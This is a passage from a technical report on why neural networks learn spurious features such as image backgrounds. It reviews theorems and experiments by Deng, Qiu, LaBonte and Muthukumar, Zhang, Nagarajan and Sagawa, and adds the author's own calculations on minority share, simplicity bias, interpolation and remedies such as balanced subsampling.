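The spurious feature grows faster if μ_inv³ < μ_spu³(1 − 2λ), which requires the minority share λ to be below one half and the spurious signal μ_spu to be stronger than the invariant signal μ_inv. At the 5 per cent minority share of Waterbirds, the spurious signal must be about 4 per cent stronger, and at a 25 per cent share about 26 per cent stronger (own calculation).

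The theorem shows that after about 1/(η·μ_spu³·σ₀) steps, up to logarithmic factors, the largest spurious weight has reached the order of 1/μ_spu, while the largest invariant weight is still of the order of σ₀. Here η is the learning rate and σ₀ is the scale of the initial weights. At that point the network's prediction equals the background attribute a, so its accuracy is 1 − λ overall and zero on the minority group.

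The proof needs a much wider gap than the inequality suggests, because it assumes that μ_inv³ shrinks towards zero as the input dimension d grows, while μ_spu³(1 − 2λ) stays constant. Near the threshold, the inequality predicts only which feature is learned first, and the network may learn the other soon after. The theorem also covers training only until the network has learned the spurious feature, so it doesn't show what longer training would do.

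Deng and colleagues trained the network to convergence on 10,000 simulated examples, with a minority share of 2 per cent and signal strengths of 0.2 for the invariant feature and 1 for the spurious feature. Its worst-group accuracy was 0.00 per cent. When they swapped the two signal strengths and kept the minority share at 2 per cent, the network learned the invariant feature, so imbalance alone does not make a network neglect the invariant feature in this model.

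### Training on balanced data first

Given the rate constants, the two groups' effects on the spurious weight cancel when λ is one half, and Deng and colleagues prove that the gradient along the spurious direction is then zero from the start of training. Their remedy, progressive data expansion (PDE), uses this result. It requires group labels to identify which training examples belong to the minority.

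Training begins with a warm-up on a small subset in which every group is cut to the size of the smallest (224 of the 4,795 images for Waterbirds). The method then adds the remaining data a little at a time (10 images every 10 epochs for Waterbirds). It uses gradient descent with momentum, in which each step follows a running average of past gradients. The momentum accumulated in the warm-up is meant to keep pushing the invariant weight upwards after the unbalanced data arrive.

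On the simulated data, PDE had a worst-group accuracy of 93 per cent (the paper's appendix gives 94 per cent for the same experiment), and ordinary training had zero. Adding the remaining data all at once after the warm-up, instead of gradually, gave 74 per cent. Resetting the momentum after the warm-up lowered accuracy only slightly with gradual expansion, to 92.5 per cent, but lowered it from 74 to 68 per cent when all the data was added at once. Gradual expansion therefore contributes more than momentum in this simulation.

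Deng and colleagues also tested the method on three benchmarks. The smallest groups are waterbirds on land in Waterbirds, blond men in CelebA (portraits sorted by hair colour), and various combinations of toxicity and demographic terms in CivilComments (online comments). The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. GroupDRO is an established method that increases the weight of whichever group has the highest loss.

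| Data set | ERM | GroupDRO | PDE after warm-up | PDE complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.0 | 86.7 | 86.0 | 90.3 |
| CelebA | 45.0 | 86.3 | 87.8 | 91.0 |
| CivilComments | 58.2 | 69.4 | 67.7 | 71.5 |

Most of the gain comes from the warm-up, and the expansion adds three to four points. Average accuracy is lower than with ERM, for instance 92.4 rather than 97.1 per cent on Waterbirds. PDE reached its best result there after about 9 epochs, while GroupDRO needed about 92. Deep feature reweighting, which retrains the last layer of an ERM network, did better than PDE on Waterbirds (92.9 per cent) when it could use the validation data.

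These results are better evidence for balanced training than for the theorem. The image networks had been pretrained, so they did not start from small random weights, and ERM reached 70 per cent accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, where the theorem's network would have scored zero. Real networks evidently learn the invariant feature to some extent, either in ordinary training or in pretraining.

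### When the spurious feature is simpler

In Deng's model the two features are of the same kind and differ only in strength. A more common explanation of why networks prefer backgrounds is that backgrounds are simpler, and gradient-based training tends to find simple rules before complicated ones. This tendency is called *simplicity bias*. Researchers have measured simplicity by, for example, the number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs or the amount of noise on a feature.

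Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, measure it by how long gradient training takes to learn the feature. Their inputs are strings of +1s and −1s, and both features are functions of separate sets of coordinates. One family of functions is the *parity*, the product of the chosen coordinates. The number of coordinates is its degree, and high-degree parities are very hard to learn because no smaller subset of the coordinates predicts the label. The other family, the *staircase*, adds up x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on and takes the sign. It is easier to learn, because each term helps the network find the next. The invariant feature always gives the label, and the spurious feature disagrees with it in a share λ of examples. (The paper uses λ for the majority share, and the figures here are converted.)

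At the start of training, the two features differ in the size of their gradients. For parities on inputs of length n, Qiu and colleagues derive both gradients, and their ratio is roughly (own calculation)

spurious gradient / invariant gradient ≈ (1 − 2λ) · n^(D/2),

where D is the difference in degree. If the spurious parity needs two fewer coordinates than the invariant one and n is 100, the spurious gradient is about 100 times as large, reduced by the factor 1 − 2λ. The group balance thus enters exactly as in Deng's model, but the complexity gap takes over the role of signal strength.

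After the network has learned the spurious feature, the invariant one grows more slowly than it would have without it. Suppose that the network uses only the spurious feature, and does so as well as possible. Qiu and colleagues show that its score is then log((1 − λ)/λ) in size, which means that it gives a probability of 1 − λ to the label the spurious feature indicates. The loss weight of a majority example is λ and that of a minority example is 1 − λ. The average loss weight is (1 − λ)·λ + λ·(1 − λ) = 2λ(1 − λ), compared with 1/2 at the start. The gradient on the invariant feature therefore shrinks by the factor

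4λ(1 − λ).

This is 0.96 for λ = 0.4, 0.75 for λ = 0.25, 0.36 for λ = 0.1 and 0.04 for λ = 0.01. The invariant feature still grows, but 25 times more slowly at λ = 0.01. The spurious feature already classifies the majority examples correctly, which removes most of the loss that would have driven the invariant feature's growth.

The same factor applies to Deng's network after the point where the theorem ends, because that network uses the same loss. If both features start from the same weight, the invariant feature takes off after

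1 + (1/r − 1) / (4λ(1 − λ))

times as many steps as the spurious one, where r is again k_inv/k_spu (own calculation, which treats the spurious weight as settling at its best value at once). In Deng's simulation this is about 1,500, which explains why a network trained to convergence had learned nothing of the invariant feature. With a minority share of 5 per cent, the factor is about 34 if the spurious signal is twice as strong as the invariant one, and about 2 if it is only 11 per cent stronger. A theorem that shows complete neglect up to the first take-off is thus compatible with joint learning soon afterwards, as long as the features are not too unequal and the minority group is not too small.

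### What the Boolean experiments show

Qiu and colleagues trained two-layer networks with 100 neurons on fresh examples at every step, so the networks could not memorise a training set. They counted the epochs until each network's predictions reached a correlation of 0.95 with the invariant feature on group-balanced data.

Learning the invariant feature took longer when the spurious feature was simpler or more strongly correlated with the label. Even a spurious feature almost as complex as the invariant one caused a substantial delay. The strength of the correlation mattered little up to a threshold, beyond which training time rose sharply. The factor 4λ(1 − λ) behaves similarly, falling by only a quarter between λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.25 and then dropping quickly towards zero. In these experiments the network eventually fitted the invariant feature perfectly even at λ = 0.01. With limited training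 data, the slower learning also led to a worse final result.

Some neurons had large weights on the spurious coordinates and kept them, while others later developed large weights on the invariant coordinates. A lemma gives a reason why the first group does not switch. If each of a neuron's spurious weights is larger than all its invariant weights combined, the spurious coordinates alone determine whether the neuron is on, and the gradient on its invariant coordinates is zero. Because these neurons keep relying on the spurious feature, a small network may have too few others left to learn the invariant feature at all.

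Networks also kept the spurious feature after they had learned the invariant one, provided the correlation was strong. At λ = 0.4, by contrast, the weights on the spurious neurons declined as the invariant feature grew. To explain this, Qiu and colleagues consider a network whose score is γ_inv times the invariant feature plus γ_spu times the spurious one. The loss is

−(1 − λ) · log ψ(γ_inv + γ_spu) − λ · log ψ(γ_inv − γ_spu), with ψ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)).

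For any finite γ_inv, the γ_spu that minimizes the loss is positive. Qiu and colleagues write that it goes to zero as γ_inv grows without limit, but setting the derivative to zero gives a limit of ½·log((1 − λ)/λ) (own calculation). With λ = 0.1, the best γ_spu falls from 2.2 when γ_inv is zero to 1.1 when γ_inv is very large. With λ = 0.4, it falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Completely forgetting a strongly correlated spurious feature therefore does not minimize the loss. But the spurious share of the total weight does tend to zero as γ_inv grows, which agrees with the max-margin classifier on the four-point data, which ignores the background.

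Networks do not always learn the spurious feature first and the invariant feature later, although several repair methods rely on this order. Just Train Twice, for example, trains a first network briefly, treats its mistakes as the minority group and gives them more weight in a second training run. On parities, where the spurious feature was much simpler than the invariant one, the first network's mistakes identified the minority group. On staircases, the network learned both features at the same time. The overlap between its mistakes and the true minority group, which is 1 for a perfect match, stayed below 0.5, and the repair did not improve worst-group accuracy. Qiu and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks are biased towards very simple spurious features, which makes these methods look more reliable than they are.

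### An XOR signal and a one-coordinate shortcut

Qiu and colleagues' lemmas assume that training has already reached a certain point. In June 2026, LaBonte and Muthukumar proved how training proceeds from start to finish for one pair of features. Each input has d coordinates, each +1 or −1. The invariant feature is again whether two of them differ (the XOR rule), the spurious feature is a third, x₃, and the rest are noise. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains both layers of a ReLU network, using a fresh random batch at each step.

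This kind of network can learn XOR without the shortcut from roughly d examples, up to powers of log d. The question is whether it still does so when the shortcut is present. The proof divides training into phases.

**Phase Ia** lasts only about √(log d / d)/η steps. Each neuron has an output weight a that keeps its sign throughout training. A neuron helps if it responds to x₃ = +1 when a is positive, or to x₃ = −1 when a is negative. In about half of the neurons, the weight on x₃ starts with the opposite sign to a. This weight shrinks, passes through zero and takes the sign of a.

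**Phase Ib** lasts about log(log d)/η steps. Each step multiplies the weights on x₃ and on the XOR signal by a constant factor and adds a fixed amount, which is smaller by a factor of √d for XOR. Qiu's ratio is also √d for two features whose degrees differ by one. The weight on x₃ gets ahead but does not yet suppress the growth of the XOR weight. By the end of the phase, the network's prediction equals x₃ on almost every input.

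**Phase II** takes up most of the training. Majority examples now have a margin of about +γ and minority examples one of about −γ, where γ grows with the square of the weight on x₃. The weight w on x₃ changes per step by about

η · w · (1 − λ − ψ(γ)),

so its growth slows down as γ increases. The growth of the XOR weight is also smaller by a factor of exp(−γ), because the network is already right about the majority examples and they have little loss left. By the end of the window γ is about log(log d), and exp(−γ) is about 1/log d.

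The proof requires the weight on x₃ to keep growing throughout the window, so λ must stay below exp(−γ). This leads to the main condition of Theorem 3.2, that the minority share shrinks faster than 1/log d. Under this and some conditions on width, batch size and initial weights, accuracy after about log(d)/η steps tends to 1 on the majority group and 0 on the minority group as d grows, and is within d^(−C) of these limits for a constant C. Without the shortcut, the network would need about as many steps to learn XOR, and about as many training examples if the initial weights are not too small.

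The condition on λ is hard to apply to a given data set because the theorem concerns a sequence of problems in which λ·log d goes to zero, and it gives no cut-off for any single d. It therefore doesn't show that a minority share of a few per cent is small enough, even though that is below 1/log d, which is 0.22 for d = 100 and 0.07 for d = 1,000,000. LaBonte and Muthukumar describe this limit as an extreme case in which the minority proportion vanishes.

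### What happens when the minority share stays constant

For constant λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar prove only Phase I, in which the network starts by learning the shortcut. The later results come from simulations with d = 100, networks of 10 or 50 neurons and batches of 5,000 examples. When λ was large enough, the weight on x₃ rose, overshot and fell again, and several neurons learned the XOR signal around step 500. The network eventually classified both groups perfectly. As in Qiu's experiments, it had separate neurons for the two features, and the share of XOR neurons grew with λ. Even at large λ, the network retained some of the shortcut.

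A lemma about a single idealised neuron supports the simulations. Without the XOR signal, the squared weight on x₃ settles at γ* = log((1 − λ)/λ), the same value as the best spurious score in Qiu's analysis. From there, a small XOR weight grows exponentially at the rate

R(λ) = 2λ(1 − λ) · γ*,

and it overtakes the weight on x₃ at the time log(√γ*/w₀)/R(λ), where w₀ is its initial size. The rate again contains the average loss weight 2λ(1 − λ). Compared with λ = 0.1, the crossing takes about five times as long at λ = 0.01 and about thirty times as long at λ = 0.001 (own calculation).

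The lemma's crossing at every positive λ is consistent with the theorem. If λ shrinks towards zero as d grows, R(λ) also goes to zero, and the crossing time becomes much longer than the theorem's window of log(d)/η steps (own calculation). The theorem shows that the network relies on the shortcut for as long as XOR alone would take to learn. It does not cover whether the network would later recover, but the idealised neuron suggests that it would, after a long time and with enough fresh data.

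The lemma leaves out how the growing XOR weight affects the margins, and it treats only one neuron, whereas a real network has many that compete to reduce the same loss. LaBonte and Muthukumar expect that a full proof for constant λ will need new techniques, because Phase II depends on the margins concentrating and they don't in that case. In their view, Just Train Twice should not save its first network before Phase I is over, since the network's mistakes may not match the minority group until then. They also think the separate neurons for the two features would explain why retraining only the last layer can work.

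### Features that do not predict the label at all

In all of these models, the spurious feature grows because it predicts the label, and it would stop growing if it no longer did, as in Deng's balanced warm-up. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a mechanism by which networks learn background features that are independent of the label from the start. These features are not spurious in the sense used so far, since they have no relation to the label that could break, but learning them can still lower out-of-distribution accuracy.

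The inputs are sums of many perpendicular features, each with a random coefficient. In the training data, the coefficient is y times a number between 0 and 1 for an invariant feature, and a number between 0 and 1 regardless of the label for a background feature. The invariant features determine the label perfectly. In the test data, the background features' coefficients lie between −1 and 0. A two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights is trained by SGD with a penalty on large weights.

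The mechanism starts with an asymmetry among the neurons. Random initial weights make some neurons respond slightly more to one class, and training strengthens the preference. After enough steps, a constant fraction of the neurons are on for nearly all examples of one class and off for nearly all examples of the other. A neuron receives a gradient only from examples for which it is on. For a neuron that prefers class +1, the gradient along background feature j is proportional to the average of

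(+1 if y = +1, −1 if y = −1) × (1 if the neuron is on, 0 if it is off) × z_j,

where z_j is the feature's coefficient. If the neuron were on for both classes, the two halves would cancel. Since it is on only for class +1, only the positive half remains, and the weight on the background feature grows. Zhang and colleagues call this *feature contamination*.

A network with two neurons shows why training favours it (own calculation). Let the score be

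ReLU(x_inv + v·x_bg) − ReLU(−x_inv + v·x_bg),

and let x_inv = y and x_bg = 1 in training. For v between 0 and 1 the margin is 1 + v for both classes, because the background adds v to whichever neuron is on. Raising v therefore lowers the training loss, although the background says nothing about the label. If x_bg changes to −1 at test time, the margin becomes 1 − v. At v = 1 both neurons are off and the score is zero for every input, so the invariant feature no longer has any effect on the prediction.

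Zhang and colleagues prove that after training, the network's loss is close to zero on data like the training data but stays at a constant level, up to logarithmic factors, on the shifted data. This is the hinge loss, which is 1 for a score of zero, so the result does not by itself determine the accuracy. With a linear activation instead of the ReLU, the two classes' contributions cancel and the background weights stay negligible, so the failure comes from the non-linearity. In the two-feature Gaussian model, by contrast, a linear classifier errs because the background helps it on the training data.

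Removing correlations would not cure feature contamination, because the background in the model is already equally common in both classes. There is no minority group to give more weight to, and a perfectly balanced training set has the same problem. Deng's warm-up avoids it only because the network in that model processes each patch separately, so the invariant feature cannot activate a neuron's response to the background (own reasoning). In most real networks, the same neuron receives both. The growth of the neurons' response to the background depends on the background coefficients having a non-zero average in training, because the leading term of the gradient would otherwise vanish.

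The evidence from large networks is indirect. Zhang and colleagues trained new networks to reproduce the internal representations of six pretrained models, including versions of CLIP, an image model known for its robustness to shifts. Each new network had the same design as the model it copied, and both were tested on eight collections of shifted images. The new networks did about as well as the originals on ordinary data. On the ImageNet-based collections, they closed only about half of the average robustness gap between standard models and the originals, and on two other collections they did worse.

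Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations in the representations should affect both networks alike, so something else must cause the gap. This is reasonable but does not rule out other causes. The new networks were trained only on ordinary images, so training did not constrain how they would represent the shifted ones. Two findings give more direct support. Neurons in the trained networks became more selective between classes, and a network trained on CIFAR-10 images with a red border unrelated to the label learned features with clear differences in colour. The second finding rests on visual inspection and does not measure lost accuracy.

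Zhang and colleagues suggest restricting the weight updates to the directions of the invariant features, but nobody knows how to find these directions without being told what they are. They also conjecture that a network pretrained on diverse data keeps the uncorrelated features but represents them linearly, so they no longer interfere with the invariant ones.

### Which conditions lead to joint learning

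The results on spurious features fit together once one compares their conditions. All four entries in the table concern networks of two layers.

| Result | Features (invariant; spurious) | Minority share λ | Length of training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, theorem | one direction each; spurious much stronger | below 1/2 | until the spurious weight is large | invariant weight near its initial value |
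| LaBonte and Muthukumar, theorem | XOR; one coordinate | shrinks faster than 1/log d | about log(d)/η steps | prediction follows the spurious feature |
| LaBonte and Muthukumar, simulation | XOR; one coordinate | constant and large enough | longer | both, in separate neurons |
| Qiu and colleagues, experiments | parities or staircases; spurious simpler | 0.01 and above | until the network has learned the invariant feature | both, in separate neurons |

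A steep activation makes the outcome more sensitive to small differences between the features. With linear growth, an invariant feature that grows at 90 per cent of the spurious feature's rate ends up with 90 per cent of its weight. With cubic activation, it has only about a tenth of the spurious weight when that weight reaches 1. Even a cubic network can learn both features if their rates are close. With the agreement rates in Chen and colleagues' simulation (75 and 85 per cent) and equal signals, the rate constants in Deng's model are proportional to 0.5 and 0.7. The invariant feature then takes off after about 1.8 times as many steps as the spurious one (own calculation), so for most practical purposes the network learns them together.

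A spurious feature that is simpler than the invariant one has a larger gradient at the start of training, and for parities this advantage grows with the input dimension. When the two features are similar in complexity, or when each can be learned in small steps, as with staircases, the network learns them together. The delay in learning the invariant feature is then smaller, though Qiu's experiments show that some delay remains.

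Once the spurious weight reaches its optimal value, the minority examples provide half of the remaining push towards the invariant feature, however few they are. The total push is proportional to λ(1 − λ), where λ is the minority share of the training data. The network therefore relies on the spurious feature for longer when λ is small, even if both features are equally easy to learn. If there are no minority examples, the loss on every training example can become arbitrarily small without the network using the invariant feature.

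**Training time.** The two theorems that show neglect of the invariant feature cover only a limited period of training, whereas the experiments that show joint learning ran for longer and used fresh data throughout. A network with a fixed training set may never reach joint learning, because it can instead reduce the loss on its few minority examples by memorising them. Longer training does not remove feature contamination, because the background weight in that model grows together with the invariant one.

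## Why fitting every training example can favour the spurious feature

Large models can memorise their minority examples because they have enough weights to fit every training example, including mislabelled ones, which is called *interpolation*. Many different sets of weights interpolate the same data, and the training method determines which one the model learns. A linear model trained long enough learns the max-margin classifier, which up to scale has the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) among all those that give every example a margin of at least 1. We can therefore compare features by the squared norm needed to fit the training data when relying on each one, counting both the weight on the feature and the weights that memorise the examples it gets wrong.

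### What each feature costs

In this model, each input has an invariant feature with value ±μ_inv, a spurious feature with value ±μ_spu, and d further coordinates of independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The invariant feature always matches the true label, and the spurious feature disagrees with the true label in a share λ of the n training examples. A share η of the training labels are wrong (η was the learning rate in the previous section). The calculations in this section are this report's own.

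A weight of 1/μ_inv on the invariant feature gives each correctly labelled example a margin of 1 and adds 1/μ_inv² to the squared norm. A mislabelled example then has a margin of −1 and needs another 2. The classifier can supply this from the example's own noise vector, whose squared length is about σ²d. Adding 2/(σ²d) times that vector, multiplied by the label, raises the example's margin by 2 and the squared norm by 4/(σ²d). In high dimensions any two noise vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the other examples' margins barely change. The total is

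cost_inv ≈ 1/μ_inv² + 4ηn/(σ²d).

The spurious feature contradicts the given label if the example is in the minority and correctly labelled, or in the majority and mislabelled. Relying on it therefore costs

cost_spu ≈ 1/μ_spu² + 4[λ(1 − η) + η(1 − λ)]n/(σ²d).

Suppose μ_inv = 1, μ_spu = 2, λ = 0.05, n = 4,000 and σ²d = 1,000. With clean labels, fitting every training example takes a squared weight norm of 1.00 using the invariant feature and 1.05 using the spurious one, because memorising the 200 minority examples increases the norm slightly more than the stronger signal reduces it. With 10 per cent label noise, the invariant feature needs 2.60 and the spurious one 2.49. The noise adds 400 exceptions to the invariant feature but a net 360 to the spurious one, because flipping the label of a minority example makes it agree with its background.

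This comparison is rough. It needs noise vectors that are nearly perpendicular, which requires d to be much larger than n (σ = 0.1 and d = 100,000 would do). It also considers only the two pure strategies, and it fixes the margin from the chosen feature at 1. A classifier can lower the cost by relying on the feature for a margin m below 1 and making up the difference on every example from its noise. If the feature contradicts a share q of the labels, the cost is then

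m²/μ² + (n/(σ²d)) · [(1 − q)(1 − m)² + q(1 + m)²].

The table compares the costs when m is fixed at 1, when m takes its best value, and when the classifier uses both features with the best weights.

| Labels | Invariant, m = 1 | Spurious, m = 1 | Invariant, best m | Spurious, best m | Both features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| 10% wrong | 2.60 | 2.49 | 1.95 | 2.05 | 1.75 |

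With the best m, no amount of label noise reverses the order. At the optimum every example has a margin of exactly 1, so training amounts to least-squares regression on the labels. Label noise multiplies each feature's correlation with the label by the same factor, 1 − 2η. The reversal at m = 1 therefore came from fixing m.

The classifier that uses both features is much cheaper than either pure strategy. The ratio of the two features' contributions to its score is

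m_spu / m_inv = ((1 − 2λ)/μ_inv²) / (4λ(1 − λ) · n/(σ²d) + 1/μ_spu²).

Here the ratio is 0.89, so the two contributions almost cancel on a minority example. If the ratio were above 1, the classifier would misclassify most minority examples outside the training set. More training data lowers the ratio (to 0.51 for n = 8,000), and a smaller minority share raises it. The factor 4λ(1 − λ) also controls how slowly a network learns the invariant feature once it has learned the spurious one.

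### Geometric skew

In the clean-label row, the invariant feature predicts every label perfectly, but the smallest-norm classifier still gives the spurious feature almost as much influence. The four-point data set of cows and camels could not reproduce this failure because it has no noise coordinates that the classifier could use to memorise examples.

Nagarajan and colleagues explained the failure without assuming any particular kind of noise. In their "easy-to-learn" tasks, the invariant features predict the label perfectly and have the same distribution in every environment. The spurious feature takes two values in training, is independent of the invariant features given the label, and has its own coordinate.

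Nagarajan and colleagues base their explanation on a handwritten-digit task, in which a classifier separates the digits 0–4 from 5–9 using invariant features from 50,000 random ReLU units. The norm of the max-margin classifier grew with the number of training images. They do not prove why, but suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult images. The norm also grows in the worked example above, where fitting the 200 minority examples without the spurious feature requires a norm of 0.41, and fitting all 4,000 examples requires 0.89 (own calculation).

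Write w_all for the smallest invariant-only weights that fit the whole training set with margin 1, and w_min for the smallest that fit the minority group. Since the minority is small, ‖w_min‖ is much smaller than ‖w_all‖, and this gap is the *geometric skew*. A classifier can avoid paying for w_all by letting the spurious feature handle the majority and using a multiple of w_min to correct the minority. For a spurious feature with values +1 and −1, the theorem states, up to small terms, that

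1 − 2√κ ≤ w_spu ≤ 1/κ − 1, with κ = ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖.

The lower bound comes from comparing two costs. If the spurious feature supplies a margin of 1 on the majority, it takes 1 away from each minority example, so the invariant part must supply 2 there. The resulting squared norm is 1 + 4‖w_min‖². On the other hand, any classifier with w_spu below 1 needs an invariant part that supplies at least 1 − w_spu on every majority and minority example, which requires a norm of at least (1 − w_spu)‖w_all‖. The smallest-norm classifier cannot have a larger norm than the first construction, so

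(1 − w_spu) · ‖w_all‖ ≤ √(1 + 4‖w_min‖²).

When the norms are large, this gives w_spu ≥ 1 − 2κ, which is stronger than the stated bound (own calculation). Reversing the spurious feature lowers an example's margin by 2w_spu, so the model misclassifies reversed majority examples that had a margin of 1 if w_spu is above one half. The stronger bound guarantees this when κ is below one quarter. As the minority share approaches one half, κ approaches 1 and the upper bound forces w_spu towards zero.

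The theorem covers linear classifiers, and Nagarajan and colleagues tested whether the same reasoning extends to image networks. In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, they drew coloured lines on the images, with a different colour configuration for each of the ten classes. Half of the training images had their own class's configuration, and the rest had one of the other nine at random. The accuracy of a 20-layer ResNet fell by at least about 10 per cent when the correlation between configuration and class changed at test time.

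To test whether geometric skew was the cause, they measured how far the network's weights moved from initialisation while fitting training sets of different sizes. The distance grew with training set size when the learning rate was constant, but levelled off when the learning rate decayed. Distance from initialisation is only a stand-in for the norm of a max-margin classifier, so this result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

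In a variant of the experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues added a line to the third colour channel of every CIFAR-10 image, so the line had no correlation with the label. Making the line brighter at test time lowered accuracy by at least 27 per cent. The third channel also contains a faint copy of the picture, so the network gives that channel some weight and becomes sensitive to the line. When the researchers erased the picture from that channel, changing the line had no effect. This variant does not meet the condition that each feature has its own coordinates, and it shows that a balanced training set does not remove every failure of this kind.

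They also tested a non-image data set, in which the task is to predict obesity from a person's height, weight and habits. They chose the training examples so that use of public transport matched the label in 581 cases and contradicted it in 10. The max-margin classifier was 99.5 per cent accurate on test cases where the feature matched the label and 57.2 per cent where it did not. A classifier trained on the original data, where the feature has almost no relation to the label, made no errors on the test set.

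### Statistical skew

Even where there is no geometric skew, gradient descent may take far too long to reach the max-margin classifier. The four-point data set shows this exactly. Nagarajan and colleagues solve the training equations for the exponential loss, exp(−margin), with both features of size 1 and weights that start at zero. At time t (the number of steps times the learning rate),

w_inv + w_spu = ln(1 + 2(1 − λ)t), w_inv − w_spu = ln(1 + 2λt).

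The left-hand sides are the margins of the majority and minority examples. Both margins grow without limit, but their difference converges, so w_spu rises towards a limit of ½ ln((1 − λ)/λ). The spurious feature becomes less important only because w_inv keeps growing, and that growth is logarithmic. With a minority share of 5 per cent, the ratio w_spu/w_inv falls from 0.9 at the start to 0.24 at t = 1,000, 0.11 at t = 1 million and 0.05 at t = 1 trillion. With a share of 25 per cent, it is 0.08 at t = 1,000 (own calculation).

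As in Deng's network, the first steps push w_spu in proportion to 1 − 2λ. The later steps that would correct this are tiny, because by then the loss is tiny. Nagarajan and colleagues call the imbalance in the number of examples that causes this *statistical skew*. Their general theorem covers any easy-to-learn task in which the invariant features have the same distribution in the majority and the minority, so that the max-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature. The ratio of the spurious part of the score to the invariant part then shrinks no faster than a constant divided by ln t. The constant is zero for a balanced training set and increases with the strength of the correlation.

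Slow convergence does not by itself cause errors on the four points. The minority margin ln(1 + 2λt) is positive once training starts, so reversing the background alone leaves every prediction correct. With λ = 0.05 and t = 1,000, a reversed background would cause errors only if it were about four times as strong as in training (own calculation). In their network experiments, Nagarajan and colleagues therefore varied both the strength of the spurious feature and its relation to the label.

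Nagarajan and colleagues separated the two kinds of skew by duplicating examples, which changes the course of gradient descent but not the max-margin classifier. For CIFAR-10 they took 5,000 images and made ten copies of each, one for every line configuration. This control set of 50,000 had neither skew. They then added 405,000 duplicates of images whose line matched the class, so that matching lines outnumbered the others by ten to one. A ResNet trained on the resulting 455,000 images relied more on the line than one trained on the control set. An experiment on binary MNIST, with 60,000 control images and 330,000 after duplication, gave the same result. (One sentence in the paper's appendix reverses the CIFAR-10 comparison, evidently by mistake.) The network trained on the CIFAR-10 control set was not fully robust, and they suspect causes specific to how networks learn representations.

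Statistical and geometric skew need different remedies. Showing minority examples more often corrects statistical skew, and penalising large weights speeds up convergence, but neither changes the geometry of the data. One proposed remedy for geometric skew is a max-margin classifier that scales down the margins of minority examples to make them harder to fit. This requires knowing which examples are in the minority.

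### Larger models and smaller minorities

Giving minority examples more weight in the loss is a standard remedy, but it should fail once a model can fit every training example, because the max-margin classifier is the same for any positive weights. Sagawa and colleagues observed this failure in experiments where they weighted each group in inverse proportion to its size and varied the size of the model.

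On both CelebA and Waterbirds, larger models had higher average accuracy but also higher worst-group error. The CelebA models were 10-layer ResNets with widths from 1 to 96. The Waterbirds models were logistic regressions on up to 10,000 random projections of features from a pretrained network.

| Data set | Best worst-group test error, model that does not interpolate | Worst-group test error, interpolating models |
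|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% (width 1) | above 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% (90 projections) | 42.4% at best |
| Simulated data | 28.5% | about 55% |

The smaller models could not fit the minority examples by memorising them. The best one on Waterbirds misclassified 17.7 per cent of its worst training group. Because the weighted loss penalised errors on minority examples heavily, these models had to rely on features that worked for every group. The interpolating models made no training errors, and their largest errors on new data were in the smallest groups. Without the extra weights, worst-group error was high at every model size.

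Sagawa and colleagues simulated their Gaussian set-up with 3,000 training examples and 100 coordinates for each kind of feature, changing one property of the data at a time. When they replaced the spurious signal with noise, larger models no longer did worse on any group. With equal group sizes, the interpolating models did better than all smaller ones. They also varied how informative the spurious feature was relative to the invariant one, measured by σ_inv²/σ_spu². Small models beat large ones only when this ratio was at least about 1. Increasing the ratio hardly affected the small models, whereas increasing the majority share made both small and large models worse.

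They explain these results by a bias towards memorising as few examples as possible. A model that uses the spurious feature must memorise the minority examples, while a model that uses a noisy invariant feature must memorise every example, in either group, that noise pushes to the wrong side. In a linear version with N noise coordinates, they prove that some classifier using only the spurious feature has a squared norm of at most a constant plus a multiple of n_min/σ_noise², while every classifier using only the invariant feature needs at least a multiple of n/σ_noise². Here n_min is the number of minority examples, n is the total number of training examples, and σ_noise² is the squared length of a noise vector. This comparison leaves out classifiers that mix the two features, but the full proof covers them.

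Under the theorem's conditions, worst-group error is at least 2/3 for the max-margin classifier when N is large, compared with less than 1/4 for a reweighted model without noise coordinates. The constants are far from practical, since the theorem requires at least 100 minority examples and a minority share of at most 1 in 2,001, and therefore more than 200,000 training examples (own calculation). The simulations show the same effect with 300 minority examples out of 3,000, so the mechanism operates under much broader conditions than the theorem covers.

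The norm calculation gives a similar picture of model size (own calculation). If σ stays at 0.1 and the number of noise coordinates d rises from 100,000 to 400,000, memorising becomes four times cheaper and the ratio m_spu/m_inv rises from 0.89 to 2.05. When memorising is almost free, the ratio approaches

(1 − 2λ) · μ_spu²/μ_inv²,

which is 3.6 here. This is also the ratio for the simplest linear classifier, whose weights are the average of label times input.

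Sagawa and colleagues propose *subsampling*, which means training throughout on only a group-balanced subset, like the one in Deng's warm-up. For CelebA this subset is 3.4 per cent of the images. A large model trained on it had a worst-group error of 15.1 per cent and an average error of 11.1 per cent, compared with 25.6 and 11.3 per cent for the best small model with reweighting. Discarding most of the data works because it changes which examples the classifier has to fit, whereas reweighting changes only how much each one counts. In the worked example, the spurious feature is not correlated with the label in the 400 balanced examples, so its weight falls to zero.

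Later work has looked for this memorisation inside networks. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) defines *spurious memorisation* as a network's ability to fit minority examples by storing them in a certain part of the model. The paper reports that altering small sets of weights and neurons substantially lowers accuracy on the minority group but hardly affects accuracy on the majority. This is consistent with a network that learns a rule for the majority and stores a few exceptions.

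*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) tracks the margins of individual examples during training in a simplified model. The growth of a majority example's margin always slows. The growth of a minority example's margin speeds up if the example's spurious part outweighs its invariant part, and otherwise slows less than it would for a majority example with the same feature strengths. The two groups can therefore look different during training even without group labels.

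These results all concern classification. For regression, *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* extends an analysis of regularised linear models to over-parameterised non-linear ones.

### Interpolation can rule out invariance

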